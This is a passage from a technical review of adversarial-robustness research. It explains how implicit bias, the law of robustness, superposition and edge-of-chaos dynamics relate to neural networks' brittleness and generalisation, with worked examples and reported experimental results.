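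The perturbation in the proof is a multiple of $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, which the attacker subtracts from positive examples and adds to negative ones. It is universal, meaning that one perturbation works for almost all inputs, because it depends on the cluster centres and not on the individual input. It also transfers between networks, because every stationary point is sensitive to it, whatever the network's width or starting weights. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed transfer to fragile features that different networks learn from the same data. The theorem implies that training also contributes, since a network with one neuron per cluster, fitted to the same data, would withstand this perturbation.

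For these clusters, there does not have to be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The robust network loses no accuracy, and if the clusters are tight, neither does a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, which also withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The trained network's accuracy and brittleness both follow from the same stationarity conditions, so in a sense they share a cause. But the accuracy is on new examples from the training clusters, so the theorem does not cover OOD generalisation.

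The theorem applies only to two-layer networks, and it requires the clusters to be nearly orthogonal, which limits how many there can be. A linear classifier can separate the classes under these conditions. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds with many more clusters, where no linear classifier would work. Real categories are unlikely to be so close to orthogonal. For example, cats and dogs both have fur and often appear on sofas.

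### Changing the activation or the optimiser

If brittleness comes from the bias of training, changing that bias should reduce the brittleness. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) kept nearly the same clusters but raised each neuron's ReLU output to a power $p$ and divided it by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With $p=3$, a neuron whose weights are 60 degrees from the input gives a quarter of the ordinary ReLU output.

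Small moves towards many clusters then have very little effect. In the example above, an attacker could move the input by 2 towards each of the 50 centres with the other label. If each neuron's response is scaled to 1 at its own centre, the opposing ReLU neurons without biases each give 0.02, for a total of 1. With $p=3$ they each give $0.02^3=0.000008$, for a total of 0.0004. Min and Vidal proved that a network with one such neuron per cluster withstands perturbations up to about 71 on the example's distance scale, while a ReLU network that sums the directions of each class fails at about 10.

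The new activation also affects what the neurons learn. When training starts from very small weights, each neuron turns towards a direction before it grows. With ordinary ReLU, all the examples that activate a neuron pull on it equally, so it tends towards the average direction of its class. With $p=3$, the examples at the smallest angle to the neuron pull hardest, so it tends towards a single cluster. Min and Vidal proved part of this for the early phase of training, on a simplified dataset containing only the cluster centres. It is still a conjecture that training goes on to reach the robust network. In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the ReLU network learned the two class averages, while the network with $p=3$ learned all ten centres and was much more robust.

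They also trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Higher powers made the networks more robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and slightly more accurate on clean images than ReLU did, although the neurons did not learn individual digits. As with dropout, a single change improved both robustness and accuracy. But the networks were small, and very high powers stall training because the neurons respond to almost no inputs.

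The choice of optimiser affects which solution training finds, and *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in adversarial training. A linear classifier's Lipschitz constant for $\ell_\infty$ changes to its input is the sum of its absolute weights, or their $\ell_1$ norm, so a small $\ell_1$ norm helps against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But among the solutions that fit the training data robustly, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, finds the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

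In one simulation, the two methods generalised about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points wider for gradient descent than for the other method. The parameterisation also affects which solution gradient descent finds. Writing each weight as a difference of two squares, $u_+^2-u_-^2$, leaves the set of possible linear classifiers unchanged but makes gradient descent favour weights with a low $\ell_1$ norm. Weights with a low $\ell_2$ norm generalise better, however, when the correct rule uses many inputs but each example has few non-zero values.

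Results for neural networks were mixed. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, on images of handwritten 2s and 7s. Both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images in a two-layer network, but sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 points higher on test images. Gradient descent did better in convolutional networks, a common design for images. The optimiser affects robustness, but there is no general rule yet for choosing one.

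### Why size is necessary but not sufficient

Larger networks might seem an easier remedy, since they can represent smoother functions. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that some problems do require great size. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise warrants, its Lipschitz constant $L$ must satisfy

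$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit, with $L$ near 1, needs about $nd$.

The law has three main assumptions. The model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, which must not be enormous. The labels must contain noise. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens on a high-dimensional sphere.

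The proof is short if the labels are random, +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't take both values on large regions, so one of the regions has probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$. For the function to fit $n$ examples with a sizeable share of each label, a fixed fraction of the examples must fall in that small region, which happens with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

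Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways. An effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives an $nd$ of roughly one to ten million, which is the number of parameters the law predicts. In the experiments, by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The jump came earlier than the law predicts, but the prediction is still closer than one parameter per example, which would be tens of thousands. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative". The effective dimension is a guess, and the experiments measured robust test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes, whereas the law concerns training error and smoothness in $\ell_2$.

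Later work tested how much the result depends on its assumptions about the inputs. For arbitrary bounded inputs, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved only the weaker bound $\sqrt{n/p}$, which does not imply a need for $d$ times as many parameters. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that the original rate still holds for inputs with a weaker form of concentration and for inputs that arrive in a dependent sequence, such as successive states of a random process.

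The law depends on label noise. The cluster example has no label noise, and its robust network has 100 neurons and about one million parameters. A training set of the size Frei and colleagues require would have about 8,500 examples, so $nd$ would be 85 million. The robust network can have far fewer parameters than that because it does not have to memorise random errors. Bubeck and Sellke also note that stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise would avoid the law's size requirement.

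Even where the law applies, it gives only a lower bound on size. Small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but training a large one does not guarantee a smooth fit. The theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for networks of any width, so adding neurons does not remove the brittleness they describe. Peter also cites Bombari and colleagues, who found that random-feature models, which fix their first layer at random and train only the output weights, stay non-robust at every size. Another model in the same study reached the smoothness the law permits once it had about $nd$ parameters. In these settings, size makes robustness possible, but the architecture and training method determine whether a network achieves it.

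### Same picture, different network

Implicit bias could also affect how a network computes its answers, even when they are all correct. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so one picture shows the network's behaviour on every input. Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

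The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing parents from 15 candidates in each generation. Its evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and occasionally added neurons, and no visitor had to aim for a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

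The two networks produced pictures that looked identical, but their internal neurons behaved differently. The evolved network had a left-right symmetric pattern in its early layers and separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull became symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network compute what one shared piece could, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

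Kumar and colleagues next varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights moved the mouth up or down or made the skull wink, but the image was still recognisably a skull. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. This is brittleness to changed weights, not to adversarial perturbations of the input. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results, as did networks that used only ReLU neurons. They also varied the weights in random directions, in case varying single weights was misleading, and the difference between the evolved and trained networks remained.

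The experiment does not isolate gradient descent as the cause, because the evolved network also grew from a simpler one, produced symmetric images along the way and depended on human choices. In an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks when the goal was to match a Picbreeder image. This suggests that training towards a fixed target may matter more than using gradients. The experiment also does not test OOD generalisation, because training covered every pixel.

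Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that fractured representations may harm generalisation in large models where training data are sparse, because a rule learned in one context is not available in another. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. An image generator from March 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures fit the hypothesis, but they could also come from differences in how often the training data contained each case.

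Kumar and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an analysis of the inside of a network trained on Othello moves. The analysis found many narrow rules for particular squares in place of the game's general rules. But nobody has yet shown that making a large model's representation less fractured improves its OOD generalisation. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that fractured and entangled circuits probably lead to superposition, in which features have overlapping directions, but their experiments did not test this.

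## Storing more features than there are dimensions

With superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This lets a network of fixed size use more of the properties that predict the right answer, but the overlap means that a change in one feature can interfere with the reading of another. Superposition may therefore be a common cause of good generalisation and brittleness.

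### Reading one feature among many

Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and is present in an input with strength $a_i$. The layer's activations are then $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. To read feature $j$, the next layer takes the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h=\sum_i a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The feature's own strength has a coefficient of 1 because $v_j\cdot v_j=1$. The remaining sum is interference, where every other feature contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with $v_j$. The interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other.

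With more features than dimensions, some overlap is inevitable. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a result from 1974 that sets the minimum. Among $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

or more. For 101 features in 50 dimensions this is 0.101. At best, then, every pair overlaps by about 0.1, some positively and some negatively.

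This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input. If three other features are present at strength 1, the interference is at most 0.3. The next layer can remove it by subtracting 0.3 from each readout and replacing negative results with zero.

An attacker can change the strengths of all the features at once, say by 0.05 each. The attacker raises feature $j$ and every feature that overlaps positively with it, and lowers every feature that overlaps negatively. The 100 other features together move the readout by $100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5$, and feature $j$ itself adds 0.05. The total of 0.55 is enough to pass the threshold of 0.3, so the next layer registers a feature that is almost absent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically moving the readout by about 0.07.

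Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier also failed because many small effects added up, but each of its pixel weights helped it classify clean images. The sensitivity to the other 100 features here has no use and is a side effect of storing them in the same space.

The size of the effect depends on the norm used to limit the attack. The readout has a weight of 1 on its own feature and ±0.1 on each of the 100 others, so its weight vector has length $\sqrt{1+100\times0.01}\approx1.41$. Interference therefore makes this readout 11 times as sensitive to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but only 1.4 times as sensitive to an $\ell_2$ attack.

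Brittleness also depends on how the directions are arranged. A layer could store 100 features in 50 dimensions as 50 pairs of opposite directions. Each feature would then overlap with only one other, and the same $\ell_\infty$ attack would move its readout by 0.10. So two layers with nearly the same number of features per dimension can differ greatly in how brittle they are.

### What the overlap buys

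Opposite pairs also show why superposition is useful. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. With two features and one dimension, a network can store $a_1-a_2$ and decode a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. The reconstruction is exact unless both features are present, when they partly or wholly cancel.

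If two features each occur independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one input in 10,000. A network that ignored one of them would make an error on one input in 100, so storing both is clearly better, and the advantage grows as the features become rarer. When features were common, the networks of Elhage and colleagues kept only the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs and later in shapes such as pentagons. Elhage and colleagues describe such a network as a noisy simulation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

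Liu and colleagues measured how superposition affects the loss as networks get wider. They used a similar reconstruction task and controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights. Strong decay left rare features unrepresented, while reversing the rule pushed every feature's vector towards length 1.

With little superposition, the loss came almost entirely from ignored features, and how quickly it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from squared overlaps between features. These overlaps are typically about $1/m$ in $m$ dimensions, so doubling the width halved the loss. The pattern held for several distributions of feature frequency, as long as no small group of features dominated. At the same width, networks with more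 superposition also had lower loss.

Liu and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in four families of openly available language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. The average squared overlap between the tokens' output directions fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$. The match is good, but it isn't conclusive because wider models in these families are also deeper, and depth reduces loss too.

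### Capacity or generalisation?

In the title of Liu and colleagues' paper, "robust" means that the scaling law holds for many feature frequencies, not that the model withstands altered inputs. Their toy experiments measure average loss on new examples from the training distribution, so they show that superposition increases capacity, but not that it improves OOD generalisation.

Extra capacity could help indirectly. A network that can represent both a bird's shape and the background can use the shape when the background is misleading. But the extra capacity can equally hold more spurious features. Elhage and colleagues mention a more specific benefit of representing features as directions, which is that a rule learned for a direction can apply far from the training examples. But this benefit comes from using directions, and would be at least as large if they did not overlap.

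Overlap could even harm one kind of OOD generalisation. Storing two features as opposites works only because they rarely occur together. If new data often contain both, the features cancel and the network detects neither. This would be a failure on a new combination of familiar parts, like the blue cube described earlier. Adversarial attackers can exploit a similar weakness because, as Stevinson and colleagues note, they can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. If this reasoning is right, superposition links brittleness to failures of OOD generalisation, whereas a shared cause of brittleness and OOD generalisation would have to link brittleness to successes. Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning.

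### Attacks on small networks

The link between superposition and brittleness has much better support. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily reduce this vulnerability, because superposition can be the best solution for a narrow network even with unlimited data.

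Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a gradient-based attack on 30 networks, each of which compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how rare the features were from network to network. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the rarity of features also changes the test inputs, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of features per dimension. They argue that the change in inputs should make this effect look smaller than it is.

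They then reversed the experiment by training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension and, in the pair of networks they examined closely, halved the average interference. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, which suggests that the arrangement of the features had also changed.

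Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task that let them predict individual attacks. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then computes a score for each class. Because they knew the labelling rule, they could recompute the true label after every perturbation and count only genuine errors.

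The best $\ell_2$ attack that turns class A into class B changes each input in proportion to

$$v_i\cdot(v_B-v_A),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of the class that the input supports. Evidence for a third class therefore changes too if that class's direction is closer to B than to A, or the reverse. Projected gradient descent found almost exactly these perturbations. Their cosine similarity with the prediction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. In a linear network, this agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the gradient that the attack follows is itself built from differences between class directions. The result also held when the network's output included a nonlinear step.

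Removing the compression is a more informative test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class its own direction at right angles to the rest, and all 1,000 attempts at each attack size failed. Any perturbation large enough to change the network's answer also changed the true label. The table below gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.2.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
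|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Moving along a row increases both compression and the number of classes, and more classes alone make the task harder. But one extra class is unlikely to explain why robust accuracy was 92.0% for a network with 5 classes in 5 dimensions and 31.0% for one with 6 classes in 2 dimensions. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

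### Why attacks transfer

Interference may also explain why an attack made for one network can fool another. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change how much they overlap, so two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attack.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how networks arranged their features by changing which features tended to occur together in the training data. Networks avoid overlap between features that often occur together, because interference does harm when both are present. When the features were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement,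 and 98% transferred.

This account is compatible with the earlier explanations, which attribute the transfer of attacks to shared fragile features and to the bias of gradient descent. It also predicts that two networks that use the same features but arrange them differently will each resist attacks designed for the other.

Networks trained on photographs tend to arrange their classes in similar ways. On CIFAR-10, the pattern of overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 across independently trained networks, and similar-looking classes such as cats and dogs were close together. The similarity disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of other images. That network classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and spaced the classes evenly, in an order that changed from run to run. If interference in the final layer explains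 why attacks transfer between networks, attacks should transfer less well between networks like this one, which would be a useful test.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers must estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a network's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. The reconstruction should be harder when a layer packs more features together.

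Gorton and Lewis applied the method to versions of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduced superposition, and say that they can think of no other cause. However, the robust networks' activations may vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

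A separate measurement fits the idea that attacks exploit interference. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and images attacked by projected gradient descent activated 351. Images attacked by a weaker one-step method activated 128.

These experiments changed robustness and observed superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do the reverse in a real network, so they tested only one direction of cause and effect in ResNet18. Adversarial training might reduce superposition as a side effect while making the network robust in some other way.

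Stevinson and colleagues came closer to the missing test by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches. They measured how much each attack pushed the image towards every class, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the class the attack produced, since the attack affects those by design.

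For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. For the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. The high correlation is partly a result of the design, because with 2 dimensions all ten scores depend on the same two numbers. Any change that raises the score for "car" therefore also moves the other scores, in a pattern that the class directions largely determine.

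Narrowing the layer also reduced clean accuracy, which might have produced the trend by itself. Results from ResNet-50, a larger network of a different design, make this less likely. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.2% to 94.5% as the layer narrowed, while the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.80.

But this kind of correlation describes the form of an attack, which can match the prediction without making the attack more likely to succeed. Stevinson and colleagues also measured the transformer's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, on images attacked with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and fog.

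| Dimensions before the class scores | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

They argue that if brittleness came from a general lack of capacity, robust accuracy would have risen along with the other two. But the same figures fit poorly with their own explanation. Going from 2 dimensions to 10 reduced the average overlap between class directions in the final layer from about 0.61 to 0.12, yet robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. As a share of the clean images the network classified correctly, it fell from 20% to 15%.

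A likely reason is that the earlier layers still had overlapping features or other weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so repairing one layer may leave another just as easy to attack.

This table also provides the closest test of the shared cause in these studies, because corrupted images are a mild form of OOD data. Accuracy on them was 85% to 87% of clean accuracy at every width, so more overlap in the final layer neither helped nor hurt OOD generalisation beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. This doesn't settle the question, because the result covers only one layer of one network and the corruptions leave the main features of the image in place. But there is no positive evidence so far that superposition produces OOD generalisation. Without such evidence, superposition can be considered at most a cause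 of brittleness and of ordinary accuracy.

### What adversarial training does to the features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. If superposition causes brittleness, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

They estimated the number of features a layer uses by training a sparse autoencoder and calculating each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The number of effective features is

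$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F=4$. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2, because the three small shares add little. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks with a known structure, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

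Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects, with increasing amounts of adversarial training. With only two classes to separate, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Among digit classifiers with one hidden layer, small networks (8 hidden units) lost features and large ones (512) gained them, even with ten classes.

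Bereska and colleagues found that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the late layers gained up to four times as many. The late gains disappeared when they cut the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that a network gains features as a defence if it has spare capacity and loses some if it doesn't. This may explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only reductions, since their ResNet18 had to separate the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The two studies also used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

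Some results do not fit this explanation. Mild adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features, and stronger training then reduced it below the starting point. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. The measure also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues make no claim about which change causes the other.

Their results rule out the simple claim that more robust networks always have less superposition, but interference could still cause brittleness, because $F$ counts features without measuring how they overlap. Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two networks that each store three features in two dimensions, one for each class. In both networks, classes 1 and 2 have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the direction of class 3 is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, it is equally close to both, and an attack from class 1 to class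 2 does not involve it. If the direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the same attack strongly changes the evidence for class 3.

When adversarial training does reduce superposition, the network loses features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis and counted the features whose directions had shrunk almost to zero. At each of four levels of sparsity, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones.

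Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features, which take values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, which take values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100. This reverses Gorton and Lewis's explanation. The adversarially trained network drops features because an attacker can easily change them, and superposition then decreases because fewer features are left to store.

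The experiment makes this outcome very likely, though. The attack can be up to 10% as long as the average input. In this dataset that is about 1, five times the largest value of a weak feature, and no network could preserve a weak feature against such an attack. Dropping one also adds little to the loss, which depends on squared errors, because a weak feature contributes about 900 times less than a strong one. In the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the weak features together gave better accuracy than the strong feature. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which the effect appears, and notes that reconstructing a list of numbers is much simpler than classifying real data.

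Still, the result suggests that robustness could lower accuracy by making the network drop useful but fragile features. Elhage and colleagues had already predicted that robust networks would perform worse because they would have to represent fewer features. In their brief trial of adversarial training, superposition disappeared completely only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length.

### Would more dimensions remove the problem?

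Gorton and Lewis write that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between capacity and robustness is unavoidable. This is true only if the network has a fixed width and must represent a fixed set of features. When a network has as many dimensions as features, the features' directions need not overlap, and the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues was both accurate and robust in this case. The trade-off is therefore contingent, in the sense used earlier, on the size of the network.

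Adding a few dimensions is not enough, however. In the example with 101 features, if every pair overlaps as little as possible, the attack moves a readout by 0.55 in 50 dimensions, about 0.31 in 80 and still 0.18 in 95. The shift falls to 0.05 only with 101 dimensions.

Larger networks may also fill the new space with more features. Language contains a long tail of rare names, facts and phrases, and each one that a model represents lowers its loss slightly. Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries for larger models, which suggests that the number of features grows with the model. They also cite a finding that, without adversarial training, larger models are only slightly more robust than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition so that small models can match the performance of larger ones. If superposition contributes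 to brittleness in language models as it does in toy networks, following that advice could make them easier to attack.

Training may also leave available dimensions unused. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer on CIFAR-10, and counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations. The number was 29 with weak weight decay and 6 with strong weight decay, which is fewer than the ten classes. The correlation between the attacks and the pattern predicted from interference rose from 0.14 with weak decay to 0.79 with strong decay. A network can therefore crowd its classes together even when it has far more dimensions than classes, so removing the interference would require changing how training uses the dimensions as well as how many there are.

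## How small differences grow through layers and through generated text

Interference lets many small changes add up within one layer. A deep network can also amplify a difference from each layer to the next. Researchers who study this borrow from the theory of dynamical systems, which describes how a state, such as the weather, changes when a rule is applied to it repeatedly. Some of them argue that networks work best on the boundary between damping small differences and amplifying them.

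### The rate of growth

Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, gives the example of repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole part. After five steps, 0.37 becomes 0.84 and 0.38 becomes 0.16. If the numbers lie on a circle, so that 0 and 1 are the same point, the distance between them doubles at every step, from 0.01 to 0.32. It cannot keep doubling, because no two points on this circle are more than 0.5 apart.

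The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average rate of this growth. If two states start a small distance $d_0$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly

$$d_t\approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The doubling rule has the exponent $\lambda=\ln 2\approx0.69$. Nearby states converge when the exponent is negative and separate when it is positive. A system with a positive exponent is chaotic if its states also stay within bounds.

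The strict definition requires infinitely many steps, and a network has a fixed number of layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, therefore uses a finite-time exponent. For $K$ steps it is

$$\Lambda_K=\frac1K\ln\sigma_{\max}(J_K\cdots J_2J_1).$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of step $k$, the matrix of derivatives that shows how each output responds to each input. The largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the greatest factor by which all the steps together can stretch a small difference. In a network, the state is the list of activations and each layer is one step.

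### Order and chaos in random networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, which makes the growth easy to calculate. Suppose each layer has $N$ neurons, weights with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ and a nonlinear step $\phi$. If $N$ is large, a layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by about

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(h)^2\big],$$

where $h$ is the total input to a typical neuron. The random weights contribute the first factor, and the slope of the nonlinear step contributes the second. Poole and colleagues showed in 2016, as Farid recounts, that such networks have two phases. In the ordered phase $\chi$ is below 1 and nearby inputs converge, while in the chaotic phase it is above 1 and they separate. The boundary is the edge of chaos. The exponent for distance is $\tfrac12\ln\chi$, since $\chi$ applies to squared distance.

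Small changes in distance at each layer compound in deep networks. If each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs' representations by 1.1, 50 layers multiply the squared distance by 117 and the distance by about 11. If the factor is 0.9, 50 layers multiply the distance by about 0.07. Over 200 layers, the distance is multiplied by about 14,000 when the factor is 1.1 and by about 0.00003 when it is 0.9.

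Strong damping erases useful differences between inputs. Images of a cat and a dog end up with almost the same representation, so the last layer cannot separate them. Damping also makes training harder, because backpropagation multiplies by the same Jacobians and the gradient shrinks on its way back to the early layers. With $\chi=0.9$, a difference falls to about a third of its size in 19 layers, and with $\chi=0.99$ this takes 199. Schoenholz and colleagues found that the number of layers grows without limit as $\chi$ approaches 1, and that very deep networks can be trained only when $\chi$ is close to 1. Xiao and colleagues later trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers by starting with all the singular values close to 1.

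When a network strongly amplifies small differences, two almost identical images end up with unrelated representations, so an invisible change can alter the network's answer. What the network learns from one image also helps little with a similar one.

This reasoning fits random networks better than trained ones, because random weights treat all differences alike. A good classifier must enlarge the difference between a cat and a dog while shrinking the difference between two photographs of the same cat. Farid cites Storm and colleagues, who computed finite-time exponents for trained classifiers and found ridges of high values between the classes. As with the local Lipschitz constant, this sensitivity is harmful only if a ridge runs close to real images.

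### Feeding a network its own output

In *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020) used image classifiers to test whether trained networks work best at the edge of chaos. They gave each classifier a late layer with as many values as the input image, so that they could feed the layer's output back in as a new image. They repeated this hundreds of times to see whether two nearly identical starting images converged.

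They expect the edge to be best because the final state there can carry the most information about the starting image. A strongly damped map takes every starting image to the same final state, so that state carries no information about the start. Closer to the edge, the map can settle into a repeating cycle of $L$ states, and different starting images can end up at different points in the cycle. The final state can then carry up to $\log_2 L$ bits about the start, and the cycles are longest just before chaos. In the chaotic phase, tiny errors in the starting image grow until they overwhelm this information.

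They place the boundary where $\|J\|_F/\sqrt N=1$. $J$ is the Jacobian of one full pass at the average final state, $N$ is the number of input values, and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At the boundary, one pass leaves the size of a small random difference unchanged on average.

A small network trained on pictures of clothing had its lowest test loss after seven passes through the training data, when this quantity was about 1. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 did best after five passes, also near the edge of the chaotic phase. With further training, both networks entered that phase, their test loss rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened.

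The timing could be a coincidence, since long training tends to increase both the weights and overfitting. Results from two more modern designs, ResNet and DenseNet, are harder to explain as coincidence. Both started in the chaotic phase and moved towards the edge as their accuracy improved. A 40-layer DenseNet stayed chaotic even after long training, until Feng and colleagues added weight decay and dropout, which brought it to the edge and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

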